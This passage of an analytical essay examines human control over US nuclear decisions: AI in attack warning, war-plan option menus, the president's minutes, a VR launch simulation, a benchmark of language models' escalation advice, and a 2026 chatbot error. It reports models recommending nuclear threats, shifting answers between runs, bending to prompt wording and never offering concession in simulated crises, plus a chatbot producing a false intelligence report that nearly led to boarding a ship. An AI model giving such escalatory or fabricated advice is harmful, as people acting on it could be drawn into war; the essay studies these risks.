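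More recent official statements come close to describing AI in nuclear warning, but none clearly does. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies for AI software that would turn fragmented sensor data into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. Peck's *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes the request as a missile defense project and does not connect it with nuclear warning. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. Space Operations Command calls the second version of FORGE "more automated", but that automation need not involve machine learning.

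Missile defense and nuclear warning overlap. Guillot commands both NORAD, which assesses attacks, and the American headquarters that develops the operational requirements for Golden Dome. Both jobs depend on detecting and tracking missiles, so a picture that AI produces for one could easily reach officers doing the other.

Rule-based software already shapes American warnings, and commanders want newer AI in NC3, but none of these sources shows that nuclear attack warning uses machine learning. The Federation's workshop summary notes that much of the American system is too old to support modern AI in operations, which may be one reason.

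### Whether faster warnings give leaders more time

The main argument for using AI in early warning is that it would save time. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Falcone and colleagues put the launch sequence for a counterstrike at five minutes or more, which leaves at most 25 minutes to detect the missile, assess the warning, reach the president and decide. Messmer argues that AI could find patterns faster than people, giving leaders longer to decide and to de-escalate. Neuman called speed "probably the most critical thing."

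Military operations centers do seem to have room to save time. Breaking Defense (2025) describes staff officers still entering information by hand or relaying it over secure phones, and notes that NC3 used floppy disks until 2019. Ordinary software could fix much of this without AI. The Federation of American Scientists found no agreed US method for comparing AI with other ways of giving decision-makers more time, such as changing doctrine.

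In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) doubt that AI would save time. A system's high overall accuracy does not show that a particular alarm is correct. Researchers have also found inputs that fool AI programs but would not fool a person, and it is hard to find out why a neural network gave a particular answer. Since one false alarm could lead to an unjustified nuclear strike, officers would have to check the AI's output, and checking might take as long as the AI had saved.

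Neuman's own case for keeping a human in the loop supports them. He told the conference that AI is only as good as its data, and that a person has to make sure the data are right. He did not explain how anyone would check the data at the speed he wants.

Amoroso and colleagues do not estimate how long checking would take, though, and it can be quicker than doing the work from scratch. Suppose a crew needs two minutes to assess raw data and a program needs ten seconds. If the program marks the few seconds of infrared data that triggered its alarm, and the crew can confirm them in 40 seconds, the program saves 70 seconds. If the crew has to redo the whole assessment, the program adds ten seconds. AI therefore saves time when a result is easier to check than to find. That may well be true of a single missile track among thousands of other signals. It is probably not true of the judgment that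 several tracks amount to a deliberate attack, because checking that judgment means thinking through the same question again.

Checking an alarm also adds no delay when the officers would be waiting anyway. After a satellite detects a launch, minutes may pass before any radar can pick up the missile, and the officers can use that time to examine the alarm. But for the same reason, analyzing the satellite data a minute faster does little to help the president if confirmation depends on a radar that can't detect the missile yet.

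Skipping the radar would save much more time. A commander who trusted the AI might alert the president on satellite data alone. On the calm day in the Bayes example, the probability of a real attack would then be 9% instead of 99.99%. To make up for the missing radar, the AI would have to cut the satellite's false alarms from one in 100,000 days to about one in ten billion, a rate too low for any test to confirm.

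The objection by Amoroso and colleagues is therefore strongest for an opaque program that reports an attack while the missiles are supposedly in the air, and weaker for programs that help a crew find evidence they can quickly inspect. Even if these programs save minutes, the leader may not get more time to decide. Some participants in the Federation's workshop worried that AI analysis would encourage faster decisions and so speed up the conflict.

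AI could save the most time before any launch. A program that detected unusual activity at missile bases might give hours or days of notice, so analysts could spend an hour checking its warning. Presenters at the workshop were less worried about this kind of use, where people can validate the output without time pressure. But such a warning also raises officers' estimate of how likely an attack is before any sensor reports one. If the warning is wrong and nobody catches the mistake, officers will treat the next false alarm as they would in a crisis, when a report from a single sensor is enough to make an attack look almost certain.

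## War plans and option menus: judgment made in advance

Officers have minutes to judge an attack warning, while the planners who write strike options have months or years. But the planners have to guess what the crisis will be like.

### How planners make a strike option

In the United States, planning starts with written guidance from the president on what nuclear weapons are for and what the plans must achieve. Presidents rarely issue new guidance. *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump* (Mount and Kristensen, 2024) describes the guidance that Joe Biden reportedly issued in April 2024 as the fourth revision since the end of the Cold War. A new president therefore begins with plans based on a predecessor's guidance.

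The guidance is classified, but the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) summarizes it. Biden told planners to prepare to deter Russia, China and North Korea simultaneously, to try to end any conflict at the lowest possible level of damage, and to keep every plan within the law of armed conflict.

Officials further down have to make such instructions specific. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-72* (2020), the military's manual on nuclear operations, the secretary of defense turns the guidance into planning instructions, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs adds detail, and Strategic Command then writes the plans.

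Officials can decide a good deal as they turn a president's goals into a war plan. In 1974 the Nixon White House wanted plans that would keep the Soviet Union from quickly recovering as a major power after a war. The defense secretary, James Schlesinger, turned this into a requirement for "moderate damage" to about 70% of the economic base that supported the Soviet war effort. The historian William Burr describes the change in a 2005 collection of declassified documents for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

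Intelligence analysts help choose the targets. They identify the facilities and forces that matter to an opponent, then study how each is built and how vulnerable it is to a nuclear explosion. They also judge what the opponent's leaders value most, because the plans are supposed to deter those leaders. Strategic Command turns the results into a list of proposed targets.

Planners then match weapons to targets. They choose the explosive yield, delivery system and burst height. A higher burst can avoid fallout but changes the effect on the target. They also calculate an attack's chance of success and add weapons until that chance reaches a required level.

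The calculation can leave out important effects. Schlesinger's 1974 guidelines counted damage from blast but not from fire, even though nuclear explosions usually start fires in cities. Planners who followed the guidelines probably underestimated the destruction and assigned more weapons than necessary to some targets. A president who read the resulting figures would have had no reason to suspect this.

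Lawyers review the plans as well. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) summarizes ten legal documents that the command released. According to a memorandum from the late 1990s, legal advisers must review all operational plans and preplanned targets, with no exception for nuclear weapons. They ask whether each target is a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

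Those questions don't always have one answer. A 2015 paper for the command discusses businesses that help an enemy's military only by paying taxes. Some Defense Department handbooks treat them as lawful targets, but American and allied legal experts dispute this. The legal test also depends on the military advantage in the circumstances at the time of the attack, which no lawyer can know years ahead. Lawyers who review a plan early can rule out plainly unlawful targets, but they can approve the others only provisionally.

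The set of war plans prepared for the president is short. A military aide carries the "football", a case that holds communications equipment and a book of prepared war plans, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). Reader Supported News' *The President's Weapon*, a repost of an article from The Atlantic, describes the attack options as laminated sheets that have been compared to a diner menu. The planners had far more material. An outline of the 1963 war plan, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS 5056/314*, includes an annex with target lists, weapon assignments and the damage expected from every attack option. Someone has to decide how much of this material the president will see.

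### SIOP-62, a plan for one kind of war

The Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal 1962, or SIOP-62, was the first plan to integrate all of America's strategic nuclear forces. Before then, separate commands had been planning attacks on many of the same targets. The defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs approved the new plan in December 1960, weeks before John F. Kennedy took office, and it took effect in April 1961.

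Kennedy received a briefing on the war plan that September. The political scientist Scott Sagan published the text of the briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961), in 1987. The planners had started with more than 80,000 potential targets and cut them to 3,729 installations. Many were close enough together for one weapon to hit several, so 1,060 aim points covered them all.

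The plan's 14 options gave the president little to choose between. They differed in how long the forces had to prepare, and therefore in how many could take part. With almost no notice, 1,004 aircraft and missiles could carry 1,685 weapons, and with 14 hours or more, 2,244 could carry 3,267 weapons. Every option was meant to destroy the same mix of military and urban-industrial targets across the Soviet bloc and China.

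Kennedy had the authority to order a smaller attack. The plan allowed him to spare most targets in the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies, and he could have told commanders not to attack cities directly. But the briefing warned of "certain grave risks" if he carried out only part of the plan, because it was "designed for execution as a whole". His military advisers were telling him that limiting the attack might endanger the country's survival. Later waves of bombers relied on earlier ones to destroy air defenses, and weapons held back might not survive. The staff also had no effective way to change the plan quickly once the order had gone out.

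Dwight Eisenhower made the central choice in February 1960, when he approved the mix of targets and required at least a 75% chance of delivering a weapon to each aim point. The planners may have gone well beyond that. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) cites the historian David Alan Rosenberg, who found evidence that the planners wanted up to 97% assurance of destroying the first 200 aim points.

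The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the gap between them matters. If each weapon has an even chance of success, two weapons give a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, but it takes five to reach 97%. The choice of technical standard could therefore more than double the number of weapons aimed at one target without anyone asking the president.

The full title of the Unredacted article also gives estimated deaths of 104 million in China and 2.3 million in Poland. According to the National Security Archive, the commandant of the Marine Corps objected that the plan treated communist countries as a single list, whether or not they were at war with the United States. Other senior commanders called the plan a "hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy", a phrase quoted in the title of the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves as Well as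 Our Enemy"* (2004).

The Joint Chiefs had reasons for keeping the plan simple. A surprise attack could wreck American communications and command posts, and officers might then be unable to carry out a complicated order. About 800 of the aim points were military, but many of these were near cities, and the Soviets might not recognize an attack on them alone as limited. Fallout would kill many millions even if no weapon was aimed at a city. These were serious objections to adding options, but they also cast doubt on whether the existing plan could serve any sensible purpose.

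Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, had already proposed an alternative. The memo *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (National Security Archive, September 7, 1961) describes his idea of a small surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. The attack would have been far less destructive than SIOP-62, but it might also have been more tempting to use during a crisis over Berlin in which the Soviets had not fired a nuclear weapon.

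### The search for smaller options

The Kennedy administration had the plan rewritten, and by the Nixon years it offered five main options. Burr's collection gives these approximate figures for 1971:

| Attack option | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptive | Nuclear forces outside cities, and top command centers | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemptive | The same, plus conventional forces outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
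| Preemptive | All of these, plus nuclear forces and industry in cities | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | Nuclear and conventional forces outside cities, and top command centers | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory | All of these, plus nuclear forces and industry in cities | 4,000 | 6,400 |

These options differed in purpose. A president could try to spare cities and could exclude whole countries. But even the smallest option used about three-quarters as many weapons as the largest. The State Department's 1973 *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169* puts the smallest option in then-recent versions of the plan at 2,500 warheads. Regional commanders had separate plans for limited nuclear use.

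A briefing on the plan a week after the 1969 inauguration startled Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. After an exercise that May, Nixon's chief of staff wrote in his diary that the president was worried about the "lightly tossed about millions of deaths". Kissinger feared that a president might be paralyzed in a crisis because there was no plan short of an all-out response.

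Kissinger had trouble finding out what the plan contained. When the Joint Chiefs reported that it was fine as it stood, he wrote "What does this mean?" on the cover memo. In March 1970 he flew to the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Its commander afterwards reported that the briefers had "deliberately" not gone into certain aspects of the plan. An aide later told Kissinger that nuclear policy had been out of the president's control for too long.

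The military was only partly to blame. Kissinger raised the need for reform at a meeting in July 1970, but Nixon showed little enthusiasm for ordering a study. Other presidents also seem to have learned about the plans late. *A Sobering Duty*, Kos's study of presidents' experience with nuclear command, finds that existing plans for total nuclear war horrified most of them. Their horror suggests that the plans did not reflect their judgment, although any of them could have ordered changes.

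A Pentagon panel did the early work on smaller options in 1972. In a January 1974 directive, Nixon asked for a wide range of limited options. Schlesinger's guidelines that April divided the options into major, selected, regional and limited attacks. They gave detailed instructions for the larger categories but described the limited attacks only in general terms. Burr suggests that planners had trouble thinking of plausible limited strikes. The revised war plan took effect in early 1976, seven years after the briefing that had alarmed Nixon.

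Officials disagreed about whether limited options would work. Kissinger believed the Soviets would look for excuses not to escalate. The CIA director, William Colby, replied that they could escalate because they misunderstood what they saw. General John Meyer, who then led Strategic Air Command, doubted that the Soviets would regard a strike of more than a few missiles as limited. State Department planners warned in a paper that such options could make American leaders overconfident about controlling a nuclear war. A larger menu gives a president more alternatives to a massive strike, but it can also make using nuclear weapons seem manageable.

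The public record is much thinner for later decades. The National Security Archive reports some evidence that General Lee Butler tried to cut the target lists after the Cold War, but whether the cuts lasted is secret.

Current American policy calls for both deliberate and adaptive planning. Deliberate plans cover particular opponents, and senior defense officials review them routinely. In adaptive planning, planners tailor the options during a crisis. According to the Joint Chiefs' 2020 manual, they may fit new targets into an existing plan, modify a plan made for a similar crisis or write a new one.

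*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study Congress requested, describes how the options might depend on the time available. With hours or days, planners could adapt an old plan or write a new one. If a large attack were minutes away, the president would consider preplanned options.

Adaptive planning moves some judgment from peacetime into the crisis. That lets planners respond to what has happened, but gives everyone involved less time. A lawyer who might have spent weeks on a target could have an hour. Chambers and colleagues warn that hurried planners may miscalculate. Planners might, for example, recommend a strike meant to limit civilian deaths that instead kills many people and provokes further attacks.

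### Deciding early, and deciding for someone else

Advance planning has advantages as a form of human control. Analysts can check whether a building is what they think it is, and planners can look for unintended consequences before anyone is under threat. More people also get a chance to object. The Marine commandant could criticize SIOP-62 because it was drawn up in advance, whereas an option invented during a missile attack might get no outside criticism.

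Congress has a limited role in this planning. Section 491 of the U.S. Code requires the secretary of defense to brief the congressional defense committees by March 15 each year on nuclear strategy, plans and options. Legislators can ask questions at the briefing, but it does not amount to approval of the plans.

The main drawback is that old assumptions can outlast the policy behind them. In August 1973 Kissinger was trying to build an alliance with China against the Soviet Union. At a meeting on the new options, he heard a reference to categories of targets in China and asked, "What are you talking about? Is this on paper?" American planners kept China as a target until the early 1980s.

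Advance legal review may have a similar effect. According to a 2018 legal briefing for Strategic Command, in the collection that Hayes summarizes, subordinates may ordinarily presume an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary. That presumption is more reasonable if lawyers have already examined the option. But if the facts have changed since then, an officer could be relying on a review of a different situation.

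The people who write the menu also influence what the president picks from it. Suppose planners offer strikes with 50, 500 and 3,000 weapons. The 500-weapon strike looks moderate, although it would be a catastrophe. If they offer strikes with one, five and 50 weapons, the same president may regard 50 as extreme. This can happen without the planners intending it, and the president remains formally free to choose any option.

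A president can decline to strike, but the sheets in the football contain attack options, so an adviser may have to make the case for waiting. A president who dislikes all the listed options can ask for another if there is time to prepare one.

Advance judgment by planners is still human judgment, and it is partly the president's too if the president studied the options, questioned the damage estimates and ordered changes before the crisis. A president who first sees the options during an attack is relying on choices that other people made, perhaps under a previous administration.

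### When software drafts the options

AI could speed up this work. Saltini and colleagues expect it to help commanders compare the risks and benefits of different responses. In 1973 a senior general thought that adding options to the war plan would take up to two years. If software could draft new options in minutes, a president might have one that suited the crisis better than any prepared plan. People would still have to check its targets, damage estimates and legality.

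Kimball (2026) worries in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* about "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that leave out creative solutions a person might think of. Human planners left things out too, as SIOP-62 shows. But an official who suspects a gap can ask the planners to explain it, whereas a language model's explanation may not be the real reason for its answer.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what eight language models from American and Chinese developers recommend in 151 scenarios written by two experts in international relations. Of these scenarios, 76 concerned escalation in a crisis or war, and the rest covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI.

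In each escalation scenario, the researchers asked the model to advise a nuclear-armed state. It could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied the state and added sentences that raised the stakes, which produced 9,514 prompts across all scenarios. Every model answered every prompt five times, with the options in a random order each time, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

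The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of escalation answers. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude never did.

The answers often changed from run to run. All five runs matched on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Suppose a planning staff uses a program that recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, with each run independent. An officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, while one who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once. An officer who already wanted to make a threat could keep asking until the program recommended one.

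A model can be consistent without being cautious. Google's Gemini gave the same answer in all five runs on 72% of escalation prompts, the highest rate of any model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

The rate of nuclear threats or use depended heavily on which state the models were advising. Averaged across the models, it was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a smaller sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But a planning staff might use a model to play the opponent. If the same pattern appeared then, the model could make a North Korean nuclear threat seem likelier than the facts of the crisis justified, and the staff might prepare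 its options accordingly.

Wording had a smaller effect. When the researchers added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the rate of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for OpenAI's GPT and 4.1 for GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five models. For some models, the person who writes the prompt can influence the recommendation, much as a planner influences a president by choosing what to include in the option menu.

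The benchmark cannot show how well a model would write a menu, or whether it would leave out something important, which is the danger Kimball describes. The researchers wrote the menu themselves, and the models only picked from its five fixed answers. The models could not suggest consulting allies, sending a private signal or waiting for more information.

The researchers partly checked this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all subjects, they proposed 40 alternatives, and only one had a nuclear element. Most combined existing options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The sample is small, but it suggests that a fixed menu can hide some of the more cautious advice a model would give.

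No human experts answered the same questions, so nobody knows whether officers would threaten nuclear use more or less often than the models, or contradict themselves less. The results apply to the versions tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Developers have since released newer models, which could behave differently, as could a military system with its own instructions and data.

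Jensen and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Kenneth Payne, in which models led opposing states through several rounds of a simulated crisis. The norm against nuclear use did not restrain the models, and threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield. Under pressure the models reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew, so a leader who relied on them for options might not be offered concession or withdrawal.

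## The leader's minutes: how a free choice becomes a formality

Once officers have assessed a warning and an aide has opened the case of strike plans, an American president alone decides how to respond. The president is free to order nothing, but that freedom is of little use to someone who can't tell whether the warning is true and has only a few minutes to find out. Control is nominal when a person formally decides but lacks the time, information, alternatives or freedom to decide otherwise.

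### The time budget

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes around 30 minutes to reach its target, according to IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. The president has only the time left after the other steps in the chain, and the launch sequence alone takes at least the five minutes that Falcone and colleagues estimate.

Estimates of how long the president has to decide differ by a factor of about two. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS) describes a simulation that gives the president a 15-minute window. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with one of the simulation's designers, Riles speaks of being president for eight minutes and having seven to decide. If the president has 15 minutes, detection, assessment and the call take about ten. If the president has seven, they take 18, unless the seven minutes leave out the briefing. Both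 estimates come from a simulation that draws on interviews with former officials, so they are informed guesses, not timings of a real alert.

The table subtracts the other steps from the flight time. The first two rows use the figures above, and the others show what happens if one of them changes.

| Flight time | Detection, assessment and call | Launch sequence | Left for the president |
|---|---|---|---|
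| 30 min | 10 min | 5 min | 15 min |
| 30 min | 18 min | 5 min | 7 min |
| 30 min | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| 20 min | 10 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| 15 min | 10 min | 5 min | None |

A delay at any other step leaves the president less time to decide, because the missile doesn't slow down and the crews still have to verify the order. A missile from a submarine near the coast would have a shorter flight, as in the last two rows. If it took 15 minutes, the president could order a launch in time only if officers shortened their own work, for instance by raising the alert on satellite data alone. Faster software might save a minute or two, provided that people didn't need that time to check its output.

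The president can't spend all of that time thinking, either. In *15 minutes to save the world*, Borger (2021) describes trying the simulation for the Guardian. By the time a general told him to watch the clock, he had 12 minutes 44 seconds left and had not yet seen the strike plans. Spending two minutes on each of three plans would have left him less than seven minutes to ask whether the attack was real.

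The clock in the simulation counts down to the moment when the president can no longer launch the American ICBMs before they are destroyed in their silos. Strategists call retaliating before the incoming missiles land "launch under attack" or "launch on warning". A president who lets the time run out would lose the ICBMs but could still retaliate with the submarines at sea, which would survive. The deadline is partly a matter of policy, because it binds only a president who wants to fire the ICBMs before the enemy can destroy them.

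### Decisions without a countdown

A leader who has days or weeks to consider first use could ask analysts to recheck the intelligence and could call the enemy. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, quotes Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command. He sees "little benefit to sole presidential authority" when time is not critical, and suggests procedures could require a president to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council.

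Extra time does not make the choice free, though. A staff that has spent a week preparing one strike will know far more about it than about any alternative. Forces may already have moved and officials may have told allies what to expect, so refusing would mean reversing those steps.

The way advisers describe the war matters too. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments in which nearly 3,000 Americans considered a war scenario with no incoming missiles. Opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of using them as the projected deaths of American troops rose. People appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians sometimes came to support it as a "lesser evil" when the alternative was an attack that would kill millions. In a real war, advisers would give the president both the projected deaths and the alternative, and either could come from a computer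 program.

### Playing the president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the Hamburg institute, built their simulation in virtual reality. They named it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's codes. Between September and December 2021, they ran it with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. The study consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations, according to Princeton SGS. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), a data archive, contains transcripts of what the participants did and of the interviews that followed.

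Borger's run began in the Oval Office, where a muted television was showing a report on Russian troop movements. A siren sounded and an officer led him to an underground room. A voice told him that sensors had detected 299 missiles leaving Russia. Officers were highly confident that the missiles were heading for the United States, most likely for the ICBM silos, and expected two million Americans to die. Meanwhile, a Secret Service officer was talking about evacuation helicopters, and the national security adviser was stuck in traffic. Borger took a few minutes to remember that he could have the siren turned off, and by then he was unsure what he had missed.

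A military aide then put three options in front of him:

| Option | Targets | Estimated Russian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limited strike on nuclear forces | ICBM silos, major submarine and bomber bases | 5–15 million |
| Full-scale strike on nuclear forces | Russian nuclear forces more broadly | 10–25 million |
| Widest strike | Also the leadership and the industries that sustain a war | 30–45 million |

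Riles reports that two-thirds of participants chose to launch, even when warned of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. Kütt described a more lopsided result to Borger in December 2021, while the study was still under way, saying that the great majority had picked one of the three options and "only very few decided not to respond." The two-thirds figure came later and presumably covers more people, but Riles does not say how many. The margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way with 30 participants and about nine with 100.

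Weiner told Borger that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. She thinks some picked an option just to get it over with. In the interview with Riles, she said that people in a crisis fall back on the language and habits of the institutions around them, protecting military assets and losing sight of human survival.

Borger rejected all three options and ordered a counterattack only after the first missiles had landed, which showed that the attack was real. But nobody had offered him that choice, and he admits that he froze in the last few minutes.

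The experiment has limits. Nobody dies in a simulation, which may make launching easier, though a real president might feel far more pressure. The overall share also cannot separate the effect of the clock from those of the siren, the menu and the insistent aides. The designers also had a view to promote. Global Zero, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, helped design and fund the project. In Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, the team says that American policy creates "unacceptably and unnecessarily high risks" of war by mistake. A designer with the opposite view might have built the scenario differently, for example by putting the adviser in the room and adding a fourth sheet of paper.

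Using students and policy professionals is less of a weakness than it seems. The researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills, so a real president could be almost as new to the situation as a student.

A one-third refusal rate among participants would be evidence of a working human check only if they refused more often when the alarm was false. Suppose ten alarms reach a series of presidents, and nine are false. If each president has a two-thirds chance of launching whether or not the alarm is real, they will on average retaliate against six of the nine false alarms. To do better than chance, they need information that differs between real and false alarms.

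### What would let a president say no

The most direct way to relieve the time pressure is to take launch under attack out of the war plans, which the psychologist Paul Slovic and his co-author Lin propose, according to The Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions*. A president could then wait for the missiles to land, which would settle whether the attack was real. The objection is that an enemy could count on destroying the silo-based missiles and might be more tempted to strike first. A smaller change would be to keep the option but also prepare an order to wait that says who takes over if the president dies. Borger had to improvise such a plan in the simulation, where his aides advised him to delegate launch authority to the vice president.

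A president with more time could still hear only one account of events. The general in the simulation warns that without a decision the country will lose its entire ICBM force. That may be accurate, but it mentions only the cost of waiting. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *W* the extra harm from waiting if it is, and *F* the extra harm from launching if it is not. Launching does less expected harm than waiting only if:

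*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Suppose an alarm has a 91% chance of being real, as in the earlier example of two sensors that occasionally share an error. Launching makes sense only if starting a nuclear war by mistake (*F*) is less than about ten times as bad as waiting during a real attack (*W*). A briefing about silos and minutes covers *W* but leaves out *F*. To correct this, someone in the conference would need the job of arguing that the alarm is false before the president sees the options. If software wrote the summary, it would have to include that argument too.

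The menu of options is easier to change. In a survey experiment, Weiner found that more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was listed as an option. In Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, she explains that some of those who had picked the strike with the lowest casualties switched to not launching. She infers that they had wanted to refuse but hadn't thought of it under pressure. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that most people choose some form of retaliation when restraint isn't listed, even if they are deeply uneasy about it.

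Adding options can also have the opposite effect. Slovic, Post and their colleagues gave people a choice between no strike, a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and one that would kill two million. The smaller strike gained support because it looked better beside the larger one, and some people who had refused to strike when given only two choices now chose it. A planner or a program could therefore make nuclear use more likely by listing a worse alternative. Weiner wants the no-launch option to have "equal visual and audio support." For a president, that would mean a sheet listing which forces would survive, what the enemy might do next and when the president could next decide.

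These surveys tested ordinary Americans, and a president who has studied the plans might be harder to sway. Scientific American gives no figures for Weiner's result.

Recommendations create another kind of pressure. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes how the simulation presents three recommended options and, if the participant hesitates, a voice insists, "Mr. President, I need your guidance!" The formal default is restraint, because no weapon leaves without an order, but in practice a president can accept a recommended plan without explanation and has to give reasons for refusing it.

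Software could add to this pressure through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. A warning crew works with its software every day and may learn where it fails, but a president might see a decision-support program for the first time during an attack. The language models in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues often changed their advice from run to run, so a president who saw only one run could think the advice was firmer than it was.

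The president and the advisers could state their own views before they see the program's ranking, or an adviser could argue against the option it ranks first. Both remedies take time, so they suit a slow decision better than a missile alert.

Presidents also cannot inspect most of the evidence themselves, with or without AI. They can question someone who has, which helps if that person is able to give an unwelcome answer. When Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the alarm, his aides told him that nobody could know for sure. The adviser, who had arrived by then, recalled that the daily briefing had mentioned a repelled cyberattack on the warning network. Borger learned this only because he asked. If a program had combined the data, his advisers might have had only its score to give him. The president would need an officer on the line who had seen each sensor's report and knew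 which parts of the briefing a program had written.

Finally, a president may expect more blame for refusing than for accepting. Slovic (2023) argues that people who must justify a decision favor the values that are easiest to defend. For governments, that value is national security, and sincere humanitarian concerns tend to weaken or collapse when they conflict with it. In the simulation, an aide asks how the president could face the country after failing to respond.

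A 2017 survey by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino suggests that the public might forgive a strike. They asked Americans about using a nuclear weapon against Iran to save 20,000 American troops. According to Scientific American, about 56% approved if the strike would kill 100,000 Iranians, and about 48% if it would kill two million. In both cases, about 59% would have supported a president who decided to strike. The survey did not involve a false alarm, so it cannot show how the public would judge a president who retaliated by mistake.

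A machine's advice could increase the difference in blame. If a program put the chance of an attack at 97%, a president who followed it and was wrong could point to the program, while one who overruled it and was wrong would have no such excuse. Written guidance could help by stating in advance that waiting for confirmation is a proper response, so that a president who waits is following a plan. Slovic and Lin also propose requiring at least one other person to agree to nuclear use. Either person could then stop a launch and share the blame for stopping it. But finding the second person would take time, and both might hear the same one-sided briefing.

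### A false report about a Chinese ship

A near miss in spring 2026 shows how a wrong claim can pass through several people before anyone checks the evidence for it. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning to intercept the ship, according to the CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, September 2026).

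An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarizes CNN's reporting, says the system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product.

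Military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. Two of CNN's four unnamed sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, according to the passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One source called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

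People made every decision here. The analyst trusted the answer and sent it on, and commanders acted on the report. Human judgment failed early on, because nobody properly checked the claim before the military began to act on it. The analyst may have shown automation bias, or may just have been in a hurry. The second use of AI could have done as much harm as the first, since a raw chatbot answer would probably have invited more questions than a finished report.

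The case is not evidence about how a nuclear launch would go, because it involved no attack warning or nuclear order, and the aircraft could turn back. The source who said the report "almost started a war" was guessing how China would have reacted to a boarding.

The episode is also evidence that human checks can work, since officials traced the claim to its origin, recognized the mistake and had the authority to stop the operation. But it's hard to tell from one caught error how many others officials miss. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching them. Officials could also call off the boarding at the last moment, but a president who learned with four minutes left that a chatbot had written part of the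 assessment might not reach the analyst in time.

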